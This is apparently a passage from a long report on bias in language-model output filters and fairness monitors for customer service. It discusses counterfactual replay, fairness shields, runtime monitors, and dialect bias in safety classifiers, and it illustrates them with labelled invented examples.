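| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.0 | 15.9 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0 | 8.9 | 13.4 | 9.5 |

BiasFilter also worked with GPT-4o, which outsiders can use only through its text output. In dialogues designed to draw out bias, the share of biased results fell in all six kinds of test but still ranged from 21% to 82%.

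It is hard to say how much readers would notice. GPT-4's rating instructions describe scores from 0 to 39 as neutral and free of prejudice, and every average in the table was already in that range before filtering. Those averages could hide a few very biased answers. GPT-4 also labeled the training data, but scores from a separate classifier, which measures how favorably a text portrays a group, mostly showed improvement too.

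Fluency and variety of wording stayed about the same or improved in most tests, but neither shows whether an answer is helpful. In one published example, a user asks for three reasons why women are often associated with sewing. The unfiltered answer claims that women are naturally suited to quiet, repetitive work. BiasFilter's answer rejects the stereotype but gives no reasons, although a short history of paid and domestic work would have been fair and useful.

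### Prompting compared with retraining

Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, compared four prompting methods with four that change the model's parameters. They scored the responses that models actually wrote, using the same measure for every method. On BBQ questions without enough information to answer, it is:

Bias-Free Score = (anti-stereotyped answers + "unknown" answers) / all answers

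For open-ended conversations, the score is the share of final answers that are not biased, according to a majority vote of GPT-4o mini and two safety filters. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | BBQ score | "Unknown" on BBQ | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 25% | 77% |
| Warn about bias in the prompt | 53% | 22% | 89% |
| Recheck the draft answer | 83% | 66% | 83% |
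| Rewrite the prompt first | 96% | 93% | 79% |
| Reason step by step about avoiding bias | 83% | 70% | 94% |
| Retrain on anti-stereotyped answers | 52% | 13% | 82% |
| Retrain on pairs of better and worse answers | 59% | 37% | 83% |
| Subtract a "bias" direction from the parameters | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Retrain for helpfulness and harmlessness | 46% | 16% | 89% |

Prompting had the higher average on both tests for all six models that received both kinds of treatment. Rechecking the draft is the only one of the four prompting methods that works as a post-generation filter, and it raised the scores of all seven models on both tests. It also used fairly few tokens on BBQ, at 1.6 million compared with 1.2 million for the warning and 6.9 million for rewriting the prompt.

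The comparison is weaker evidence against retraining than it appears, because three of the four retraining methods used the same 8,497 examples from StereoSet, and better data might produce better results. Sun and colleagues, for instance, greatly reduced one kind of implicit bias with a few hundred well-chosen examples. Subtracting a "bias" direction raised Llama's BBQ score, but it also cut the model's accuracy on a reading test by 23 percentage points.

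The Bias-Free Score doesn't measure whether an answer is useful or correct. A model could score 100% on BBQ by always choosing the anti-stereotyped person, which would be a guess every time, or by always answering "unknown". Most of the improvement from rechecking came from extra "unknown" answers. "Unknown" is the right answer to the questions tested, but Xu and colleagues excluded the BBQ questions whose text contains the answer, and self-debiasing made GPT-4o mini much less accurate on those. The researchers checked general abilities after retraining but not after prompting. They also discarded the roughly 4% of conversation answers that didn't address the user's question, which were especially common when the model had rewritten the prompt.

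### Better wording, same preferences

There are strong practical reasons to use these filters. Like blocking filters, they need no access to the main model's parameters, so a company can use them with a model it rents and keep them when it switches to another. They also improve the text that customers read, which remedies representational harm because customers aren't hurt by insults they never receive.

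Ranjan, Grover and Polyzou (2026), in *Position*, object that correcting outputs leaves the model's biased associations unchanged. They support this with argument and earlier research but report no new experiment. They are right about the rewriter in the broadband example, because the age-based choice of plan survives the edit. The same associations are also still in the model when the next customer writes, so the filter has to work every time.

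The objection is weaker for self-correction, because asking a model to reconsider can change how it represents people during that conversation, even though its parameters stay the same. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activations of four small models as they processed descriptions of a person. The researchers measured how much the word "person" shifted between pleasant and unpleasant associations when details such as race, age or social class changed. After they asked the models to reconsider, this variation fell by 73% to 88% on average, depending on the model.

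The effect was uneven, and bias in some categories grew in every model. The variation also fell by 69% on average when the researchers gave no explicit guidance about bias, so part of the reduction may come simply from asking the model again. Zhang and colleagues did not test decisions about prices or products. For the broadband customer, it would be safer to have the model choose the plan again without the customer's age before it writes the reply.

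## Differences between customers that no single answer shows

Even if a filter blocked every insult and stereotype, a food delivery company's model could still offer vouchers to one group of customers more often than to another. The filter would find nothing to flag, because a polite apology is acceptable with or without a voucher. Training the filter on more data would not help, since it checks one reply at a time and the bias only shows when someone compares replies to different customers.

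### The argument in symbols

Let the filter be a function that receives only the text of a reply and either passes or blocks it. Groups A and B send the same complaints, and the model offers vouchers to a share p(A) of group A and p(B) of group B. Leaving aside a filter that blocks everything, there are three possibilities:

- The filter passes replies with and without a voucher. Every customer gets the model's own decision, and the group gap is still p(A) − p(B).
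- The filter blocks replies without a voucher. It does so for everyone, so the company can no longer refuse anybody.
- The filter blocks replies with a voucher. The gap is now zero, but only because the company has stopped giving vouchers.

Real filters also make mistakes, and some rewrite replies. Suppose a customer ends up with a voucher with probability v if the draft offered one, and with probability n if it didn't. A group with an offer rate of p then receives vouchers at the rate vp + n(1 − p). Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives:

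gap after filtering = (v − n) × gap before filtering

A filter that removed half of all vouchers at random would halve the gap. The gap disappears only if v equals n, in which case the model's decision no longer affects who gets a voucher.

This assumes that v and n are the same for both groups. They might differ if the reply contains a cue to the customer's group, such as a name in the greeting. Even then, the filter could not determine from one reply whether a customer with another name would have received an offer.

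*Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter deliberately built with this restriction. Its judge model receives a reply and 15 written guidelines but not the user's request, so that the context cannot influence the verdict. If the judge finds a violation, another model revises the reply until the judge accepts it. The researchers tested eight combinations of GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 262 prompts. Every reply eventually passed, although one took 144 rounds.

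One of the guidelines forbids unfairly disadvantaging vulnerable people or groups. The judge can apply it to a reply that recommends such treatment, but not to a polite refusal that only one group receives. The prompts came from a dataset of 120,640 counterfactual pairs, but the researchers treated each half of a pair as a separate prompt, so their results do not show whether the two halves got similar answers.

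### Fewer offensive replies, same gap

In this invented example, a filter cuts offensive replies from 2% to 0.1%, while the model offers vouchers to 30% of group A and 24% of group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offensive replies without the filter | 20 | 20 |
| Offensive replies with the filter | 1 | 1 |
| Voucher offers without the filter | 300 | 240 |
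| Voucher offers with the filter | 300 | 240 |

The company can truthfully report 95% fewer offensive replies, yet the gap in offers is still six percentage points.

The table is based on two assumptions. The first is that offensive replies are equally common in both groups, and among replies with and without an offer. The second is that the filter replaces each offensive reply with a clean one that keeps the model's decision. If the filter sends a standard message without a voucher instead, group A loses about six offers and group B about five, which narrows the gap only to 5.9 points. The effect could be much larger if offensive replies are unevenly spread. In the extreme case, all 38 blocked replies would be offers to group B, and replacing them with the standard message would widen the gap to 9.8 points.

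### Requirements that relate several runs

Computer scientists call a requirement of this kind a hyperproperty. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) credits the term to Clarkson and Schneider's work on security. An ordinary property, such as "the program never displays a password", defines which runs are acceptable, so a single run can show a violation. A hyperproperty defines which sets of runs are acceptable together. The requirement that identical complaints get identical decisions is met if everyone with the same complaint gets a voucher, or if nobody does. It is violated if only some do, even though each run would be acceptable in one of the other two sets.

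*The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) gives a real example from EDAS, a system for managing academic conferences. Authors could view a table of their submitted papers, including some still awaiting a decision. The conference session column showed "not yet assigned" for one of these papers and was blank for another. Neither row revealed the decision by itself, but an author could compare them with papers whose results were already out and work out that "not yet assigned" meant acceptance and a blank meant rejection.

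The same paper states the requirement that equal inputs lead to equal outputs as a formula, which in simplified form is:

for all runs π and π′: inputs(π) = inputs(π′) ⇒ outputs(π) = outputs(π′)

For vouchers, the inputs would be the relevant facts of the complaint, leaving out any group cue, and the output would be the decision.

In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry (2022) apply this idea to individual fairness, the requirement that a model treat similar people similarly. They join two copies of a model, give them a pair of similar people and calculate |h(x) − h(x′)|, where h is the yes-or-no decision and x and x′ are the two people. Any result other than zero is a violation. This turns a requirement about pairs into a requirement on a single combined model, and software can try to prove that it always holds. Language models are too large for such proofs. According to Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues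 (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, verification methods usually fail on networks with more than about 1,000 neurons.

### What a monitor has to remember

A monitor watches a system in use instead of proving something about it in advance. To check a hyperproperty, it needs access to more than one run. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) describes two main ways to do this: watching several copies of the system side by side, or storing past runs and comparing each new one with them. Storage takes more memory and time as the runs accumulate. The monitor can keep just one run for reference if every run must have the same output. But if only runs with the same input must match, it has to store an output for every different input, and there is no limit to how much customers' complaints can vary.

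Correcting decisions is harder than raising an alarm. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022) prove that no algorithm can solve the general problem when sessions arrive one at a time, although they provide methods for simpler cases. The system also cannot change a finished session. If it has refused one customer a voucher and is about to offer one for an identical complaint, a monitor can enforce consistency only by refusing the second customer too. To reverse the first refusal, the company would have to contact that customer.

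Gupta and colleagues built a monitor for individual fairness called Clemont. For each new decision, it searches all past decisions for a case that was similar but had a different outcome:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and d(z, z′) > δ

Here x and x′ are the facts of the two cases, z and z′ are the outcomes, and d measures distance. The company sets the limits ε and δ. Clemont returns the matching cases so that a person can examine them. In tests on standard datasets about credit, income and reoffending, it found that most models gave different outcomes to some similar people, though models trained to be fair did so less often. For very large image models, each check took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, a delay that would be acceptable in many customer-service systems.

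None of these tests used text. For some of the image tests, a separate model converted each picture into a list of numbers so that Clemont could measure how similar two pictures were in content. A company could do the same with complaints, but the conversion might itself be biased. If it placed a complaint in African American Language far from the same complaint in standard English, the monitor would miss the kind of pair that is most important to compare. An alarm also doesn't prove bias, since the difference may be due to chance.

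### When one conversation is enough

The argument in symbols assumes that the filter receives only the reply. Suppose the company's policy is to give a $10 voucher for every order more than 45 minutes late. A filter that also receives the policy and the delivery record can catch a reply that refuses the voucher to a customer whose order was an hour late. It doesn't need data on any other customer, because the policy specifies the right decision. If every decision follows the policy, two customers with equally late orders get the same outcome.

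*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) develops a more general version of this idea for security and for programs that run several tasks at once. The monitor constructs runs from a specification and compares them with what the system did, so it can check some requirements that observation alone could not settle. Similarly, the voucher policy lets a filter construct the decision the customer should have received.

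Other evidence in a conversation can reveal worse treatment. A filter with the price list could detect that the broadband company's model recommended a $55 plan when a $40 plan met all of the customer's stated needs. But if the policy only allows agents to offer a voucher "where appropriate", an offer and a refusal both comply, so the company needs a check that compares customers.

### Running the request again

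A company can make its own comparison by replaying a request with a different name. This counterfactual test resembles the doubled model in *CertiFair*, but it covers only the requests that customers send. The software should replay the request in a test copy of the system, or it might issue a second refund.

The two replies will rarely match word for word. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore defines fairness for open-ended text as similar behavior on whatever matters for the task. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) turns replays into formal test cases that specify the purpose of the prompt, the variants and an acceptable threshold in advance. It then scores how similar the replies are in meaning. For vouchers, such a score could mislead, because two apologies may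 be nearly identical except for the sentence with the offer. Comparing the actions that the system logged is simpler.

Replaying a request once doubles the model's work, and comparing six ethnic groups takes five extra runs. Replaying a small sample of requests afterward takes much less computation, but it detects bias without helping the customers in the sample.

A company that runs both versions before replying also needs a rule for when the two decisions differ. Suppose the gap in the voucher example comes entirely from names, and the software runs every complaint once with a name from each group. If it picks one of the two decisions at random, both groups get vouchers 27% of the time. If it offers a voucher when either run produces one, the groups' rates are also equal, but they rise to between 30% and 54%, depending on how often the same complaint gets a voucher under both names.

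Replay has several weaknesses:

- Chance can make two runs differ. For *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), an audit of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, the researchers reduced this problem by choosing a setting that makes the models' word choice less random. A company that does the same is no longer testing quite the system its customers use.
- A new name leaves every other cue in place, including the address and the customer's dialect. Rewriting a message in another dialect changes much more than one word, so it is harder to say what caused a difference.
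- Changing one attribute at a time can miss a combined effect, a problem that *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) raises for individual fairness in general. A Black woman's request might get the same refusal when replayed for a Black man and for a white woman, but succeed for a white man.

### Counting offers by group

A company can also track the group gap directly. Gupta and colleagues point out that this takes far less storage than monitoring individual fairness, because the monitor can discard past decisions and keep only a few totals. For vouchers, those totals are the number of customers and the number of offers in each group.

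In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present a tool that calculates such figures live and plots them on a graph. One line of code is enough to raise an alarm when the gap exceeds a chosen limit, over either the whole history or a recent period. They used the tool to study how the Google Play Store moderated content in December 2025. Moderation was automated in more than 90% of cases for Italian and English, but the share for German often dropped below 80% and came close to 100% on weekends. No single decision could have revealed this pattern. The figures don't show that German speakers got worse decisions, but an investigator can use them to decide where to look.

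*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that estimate the gap as a range with a level of confidence. The range narrows as decisions accumulate, and each update took less than a millisecond in the paper's tests. A company can use these monitors to detect a gap but needs another method to close it.

Group totals can also mislead. In this invented example, the company is more generous on busy days, and the groups tend to order on different days:

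| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet days | 20 offers to 100 customers (20%) | 180 offers to 900 customers (20%) |
| Busy days | 360 offers to 900 customers (40%) | 40 offers to 100 customers (40%) |
| Total | 380 offers to 1,000 customers (38%) | 220 offers to 1,000 customers (22%) |

There is no gap on either kind of day, but the overall gap is 16 points. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the company has a good reason to be more generous on busy days.

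Some tools change a model's decisions to keep the gap between groups small. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes software that receives each person's group, the model's decision and a penalty for overriding it, and then makes the final decision. The software calculates how to keep the gap within a limit after a set number of people with the smallest total penalty. Suppose there are 100 complaints, half from each group, and the limit is five percentage points. If the model would offer 15 vouchers to group A and 12 to group B, the gap is six points, and one extra voucher for group B reduces it to four.

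In tests on four standard datasets, models without a shield exceeded the limit on differences in acceptance rates in 44% of cases, while shielded models never did. With a limit of ten points, the shields lowered average accuracy by less than nine percentage points. When the goal was equal acceptance among people who deserved it, the losses were sometimes far larger, exceeding 50 points for gender in a German credit dataset.

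Shields also correct differences that arose by chance. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, note that even a fair system can produce very uneven short runs. Their newer shield therefore acts more gently, overriding a decision that would add to an imbalance with a probability such as:

α × |μ − κ|^β

In this formula, μ is the share of decisions so far that favored one side, κ is the target share, and α and β control the strength. If the target is 0.5, α is 3 and β is 2, the shield overrides 3% of decisions favoring that side when the share is 0.6 and 27% when it is 0.8. Both kinds of shield may still give or deny someone a voucher because of their group, which could count as discrimination. In customer service, it seems better to use an alarm to help find the cause of a gap, and then fix that cause.

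### Hiding names from the model

If two requests differ only in the customer's name and the software masks it, the model receives identical text, so any difference between the replies is due to chance. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) connects fairness to a strict security requirement called noninterference, under which a secret input has no effect on what an outsider can observe. Masking meets this requirement for the name and loses little, because the software can put the name back into the finished reply.

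The guarantee covers only what the software hides, so cues such as the customer's address and dialect still reach the model. Hiding more of them may remove information the model needs, such as the address in a complaint about a missed delivery.

Masking can also give false reassurance. If a company replays a request with different names but masks them, the model receives the same text each time, so the test will find no effect of the name even if the model is strongly biased against a dialect. To detect that bias, the company would have to vary the cues that remain after masking, such as dialect.

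### Leaving the decision to a fixed rule

The company could also have ordinary software look up how late the order was and calculate the voucher, leaving the model only to write the reply. Customers with equally late orders then get the same amount, whatever their names or dialects. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* discusses a relaxed form of noninterference that allows an algorithm to treat people differently, but only along approved categories. A fixed rule does this by using only facts the company has chosen. A filter can then check that the reply states the amount the software calculated.

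The main drawback is that the rule is rigid. A birthday cake that arrives 40 minutes late may spoil a party, but the customer would get nothing under the rule. The company could let employees handle exceptions, but their decisions may also be biased, so it should monitor those decisions in the same way.

The rule also has to use facts that the model doesn't supply. If vouchers depend on whether a complaint is "serious" and the model decides that from the customer's wording, that decision can be biased too. Using the delivery time from the company's own records avoids the problem.

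Even a rule based on reliable records can preserve an old inequality. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) warns that a system can make fair decisions at each step and still have biased effects in the long run. Suppose the company gives vouchers only to people who have been customers for at least two years. If group B received fewer vouchers in the past and more of its members left as a result, fewer of its members will now qualify.

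### When the company lacks data on groups

A delivery company rarely has a reason to ask customers about their religion or ethnicity, and many would not want to answer. European Union data protection law also restricts the use of this information. Without this data, a company cannot count offers by group or run a fairness shield. Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that fairness monitoring often depends on sensitive personal data and plan to add privacy protections to their tool.

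The company could guess each customer's group from their name, but wrong guesses make the gap look smaller. Suppose that in the voucher example the guess is wrong for 20% of each group, the groups are the same size, and the errors are unrelated to who gets a voucher. Then 28.8% of the customers labeled as group A (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 24%) and 25.2% of those labeled as group B would be offered a voucher. The measured gap would be 3.6 percentage points, although the real gap is six.

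Grouping customers by the race their names suggest works better when the model is reacting to the name itself. A white customer whose name the model associates with Black Americans may get the same worse treatment as a Black customer with that name. This grouping would measure that effect quite well, but it would miss bias against Black customers whose names don't suggest their race.

A voluntary survey avoids guessing customers' groups, although the customers who respond may not be typical. An outside organization could hold the answers and give the company only the totals, so that employees never learn any individual's group.

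The other checks don't require this data. Masking and fixed rules apply to everyone the same way, and Clemont compares similar cases without needing to know anyone's group. The company can also replay invented complaints, because it chooses the names and wording itself. These replays can show that the model responds to a cue, but not how many real customers it has treated worse.

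## How filters treat some groups worse than others

Even if a language model treats two groups of customers equally, the filter may wrongly block more replies for one of them. Most filters learn from texts that people have labeled as harmful or acceptable. If the labelers often marked acceptable texts in a dialect as harmful, or if a group's name appeared mostly in abusive texts, the filter learns to associate that dialect or name with harm and blocks acceptable text that uses it.

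### Early findings on dialect

Researchers first measured this in classifiers for social media. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labeled for hate speech and abuse. Tweets in African American English, another name for African American Language, were more likely to carry the label "offensive" in one collection and "abusive" in the other. The researchers trained a classifier on each collection, and the classifiers reproduced the bias:

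| Classifier's mistake | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labels a tweet "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Wrongly labels a tweet "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%). So many of the African American English tweets were labeled "offensive" that guessing that label was usually right. A company that checked only accuracy would have missed that the classifier treated speakers of African American English worse.

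Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that this bias carries over to methods for making a model's output less toxic. They applied four such methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One method worked like the selection filters described earlier, generating ten drafts and keeping the one a toxicity classifier scored lowest. Crowdworkers compared the results with ordinary GPT-2 output. Quality was consistently lower when the prompt was in African American English, and all four methods tended to change the subject.

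The researchers also measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Current models write far better than GPT-2, so these numbers are out of date. But Xu and colleagues identified biased labels in the classifier's training data as the cause, and such labels could still affect a filter attached to a newer model.

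### What recent filters flag

The dialect gap is still present in toxic-bert, a widely used classifier. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested it on 10,000 tweets in each dialect. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard American English. Ghimire assumed all the tweets were harmless and did not match them for content, so more swearing in one set could explain part of the gap.

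*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on prompts in five English dialects. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than those in standard American English. Adding typos that changed the text by a similar amount did not produce the same gap, which suggests the dialect itself was the cause. Gaps for Indian English were close to zero, so a company can't assume that a filter's results for one dialect apply to another.

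Words that name groups cause similar errors. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much content related to Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and too much counter-speech, which quotes or refers to hate to oppose it. A customer's complaint that a driver used a racist insult is very similar to counter-speech, so a filter that reads the customer's message might block the reply.

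Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested guardrails in 11 languages. They used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech and hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swear words:

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
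| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. It flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi, so Hindi speakers would seem the best treated if only false positives were counted. The sentences are deliberately difficult, and developers built these guardrails to check requests to chatbots, so error rates on ordinary complaints should be much lower. All three researchers work for or advise a company that develops competing detection methods.

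Some communities have reclaimed slurs once used against them and now use them with affection or pride. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that the guardrail WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use in a set of 300 posts, along with nearly every hostile one. Across eight systems, agreement with community members was generally worst for the slur reclaimed by Black speakers. Few customers use slurs when writing to a company, so filters' treatment of dialect and group names is probably the more common problem in customer service.

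### An audit of seven filters

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, the audit that found uneven agreement among guardrails, also tests four filters that developers use to clean web text before pretraining. Two are classifiers, and two are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms. The researchers ran these filters and three guardrails on about 308,000 English sentences from Common Crawl.

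The list of sexual terms, the blocklist used to build C4, ignores context, yet it agreed moderately with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, with a kappa of 0.50 for each. Its kappa with Llama Guard was 0.25, and the other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. The kappa between Llama Guard and MD-Judge was only 0.34. Among sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged, about two-thirds of Llama Guard's warnings concerned intellectual property or privacy, while three-quarters of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity or the portrayal of groups.

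The researchers then compared how often sentences that mention different groups set off each system:

| Group mentioned | List of sexual terms | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
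| Central Americans | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

Central Americans, transgender people and women lost the most to filtering. However, the list of slurs flagged sentences about transgender people less often than those about cisgender people. The paper's text describes all three guardrails as more sensitive to mentions of non-binary people than of men, but its table shows that Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people less often. Even the Chinese-made Qwen3Guard flagged 82.7% of sentences that mentioned East Asians.

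These percentages are so high because the comparison includes only sentences that at least one pretraining filter had already flagged. The researchers also did not match sentences by topic. Some of the flagged text advertises sex work, and if such advertisements mention some groups more than others, a guardrail may be responding to the advertising rather than the group. Nearly all the sentences mentioning Central Americans were flagged, which may be because they came from a batch of similar pages. A counterfactual test that changed only the group in each sentence would show whether the group itself affects flagging.

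Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which to remove. On average, they would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by a pretraining filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail. One of these sentences was a review praising two queer characters. The students' most common reasons for keeping a sentence were that it gave practical information or expressed a political view.

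This does not mean that guardrails are wrong nine times out of ten, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the two students disagreed with each other on 15% of them. The students were also deciding what belongs in a training corpus. A company might reasonably keep an advertisement for cannabis sweets out of its replies even if a model can safely learn from it.

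### Which groups refusals protect

Models also filter their own output by refusing harmful requests. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted the names of 41 groups into each of 800 such requests, making 32,800 prompts. One was a request for a blog post claiming that Pakistanis do not deserve good education and healthcare. They gave the prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then sorted the responses into refusals, partial refusals (which comply but add a disclaimer) and full compliance.

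The published chi-square statistics make it possible to calculate how strongly the response depended on the group, using a measure called Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / 2n)

Here n is the number of prompts, and 2 is the number of response types minus one. V ranges from 0, if the group makes no difference, to 1, if the link between group and response type is as strong as possible.

| Characteristic | Refused most often | Refused least often | V, Llama | V, GPT-4o |
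|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Religion | Jews, Muslims | Taoists | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Sexual orientation | Varied by model | Heterosexual people | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The models generally gave the most protection to groups that face the most discrimination. GPT-4o was an exception, with no statistically significant difference by gender. The models refused most requests whichever group was targeted, and about 86% of 500 hand-labeled responses were refusals. V is only approximate because the automatic labeling often confused partial refusals with compliance.

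Gemini has a separate safety filter that users can switch on or off. Switching it on barely changed the overall mix of responses, but V rose from 0.19 to 0.28 for gender and from 0.16 to 0.22 for nationality. The filter may therefore have made protection less even, although the researchers ran each test only once. The study used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether a harmless question about Mexicans is also more likely to be refused.

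### Three times as many fallback replies

In this invented example, two groups of customers send a company equally acceptable complaints, and the model offers vouchers to 30% of each group. The filter checks each complaint together with the draft reply. If it flags the exchange, the customer instead gets a message that the company cannot help with this request. The filter's false positive rate is 2% for group A and 6% for group B, perhaps because more people in group B write in a dialect that the filter misclassifies.

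| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable complaints | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fallback replies | 20 | 60 |
| Vouchers without the filter | 300 | 300 |
| Vouchers with the filter | 294 | 282 |

Group B gets three times as many fallback replies. Nobody has insulted these customers, but they have lost an answer and in some cases a voucher, which makes this an allocational harm. The filter caused all of it, since the model treated both groups alike. If the filter's mistakes are unrelated to who gets an offer, the gap in vouchers is:

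gap = offer rate × difference in false positive rates = 30% × 4 points = 1.2 points

The harm grows as a conversation gets longer. If the filter checks five exchanges and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one fallback reply is 9.6% for group A and 26.6% for group B. The mistakes would probably cluster, though, because a customer who writes in a dialect once is likely to do so again. Fewer people in group B would then get a fallback reply, but some would get it repeatedly.

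An overall average can hide the problem. If group B makes up a tenth of customers, the overall false positive rate is 2.4%, close to group A's rate. If flagged conversations go to an employee instead, customers in group B still wait for a person three times as often as those in group A.

### Better labels, separate tests and other thresholds

Filter developers can respond that these are fixable faults in the training data, and some evidence supports this. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. With no further information, 42.5% of answers were "yes". This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the writer's likely race. But some workers may have answered "no" just to avoid seeming prejudiced, and the researchers did not train a new classifier on the revised labels.

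Better labels are harder to get for reclaimed slurs. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026) had members of the affected communities label posts. Their agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so there may be no single right answer for a filter to learn. Ordinary dialect should be easier to label, because few people who know African American English would call "She at the library studying" offensive.

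Developers can also change the training method. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training, which penalizes a classifier for relying on signs of African American English. Larger models may also help. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3Guard had a false positive rate of 41.3% in English, while the version with eight billion parameters had a rate of 26.2% and missed a smaller share of hate. In Arabic, though, the larger model missed more.

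Some guardrails accept written exceptions to their rules. When Chance and Chang added an instruction to ShieldGemma that reclaimed language does not break the rules, its F1 for recognizing such language rose from 45 to 64. They attribute this to lower abuse scores for all posts, which could let more real abuse through. But scores fell more for reclaimed uses (0.13 on average) than for hostile ones (0.06), so the instruction may have helped the model distinguish them slightly.

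A company could detect the gap in the voucher example, 2% versus 6%, by testing each group separately. It would need roughly 400 acceptable messages per group for an 80% chance of doing so, according to the usual formula for comparing two rates. Small tests can also produce gaps by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if ten language groups all have a true error rate of 10%, the best and worst groups will differ by an average of 9.2 points in a test with 100 cases per group.

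*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minoritized English dialects, especially when the prompts contained typos. It tested the live product as a whole, so the cause could be the model, a filter or something else.

Hartmann and colleagues also want vendors to give companies more guidance on choosing a threshold. In most languages, the smallest Qwen3Guard flagged 40% to 50% of the harmless look-alike sentences in its loose setting and 78% to 85% in its strict one. A company that rarely receives abuse could reasonably use the loose setting.

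A looser threshold harms fewer people but may still not treat groups equally. Ghimire found that toxic-bert flagged more African American English at every threshold except the extremes. A separate threshold for each dialect could equalize false positives, but the company would have to identify each customer's dialect. A looser threshold for one dialect would also let through more abuse written in it.

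A company can also show the filter only the reply. The model usually writes in standard English, so the customer's dialect should then have little effect on the score. But without the customer's message, the filter can't recognize when a reply sympathizes with the customer's prejudice. As a compromise, the company could include the message as context but instruct the filter to judge only the reply. It can check whether this works by keeping the reply fixed, rewriting the message in another dialect and comparing the scores.

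## How to tell whether a filter has reduced bias

A company can easily count how many replies its filter blocks, but that number doesn't show how much bias remains in the replies customers receive or how many good replies the filter blocked. Both are harder to measure, and several common methods make a filter look better than it is.

### When the filter scores its own results

If a company blocks biased replies with a detector and then runs the same detector on the replies that got through, it will measure zero bias. The detector has already blocked everything it would flag, so the result will be zero however many biased replies it missed.

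The true figure depends on the detector's error rates. When Majumdar and colleagues compared detectors, Llama Guard 3 had a false negative rate of 44% and a false positive rate of 18.4% without worked examples. If 10% of a company's drafts were biased and its filter made mistakes at those rates, 10,000 drafts would divide like this:

| | Biased | Acceptable | Share biased |
|---|---|---|---|
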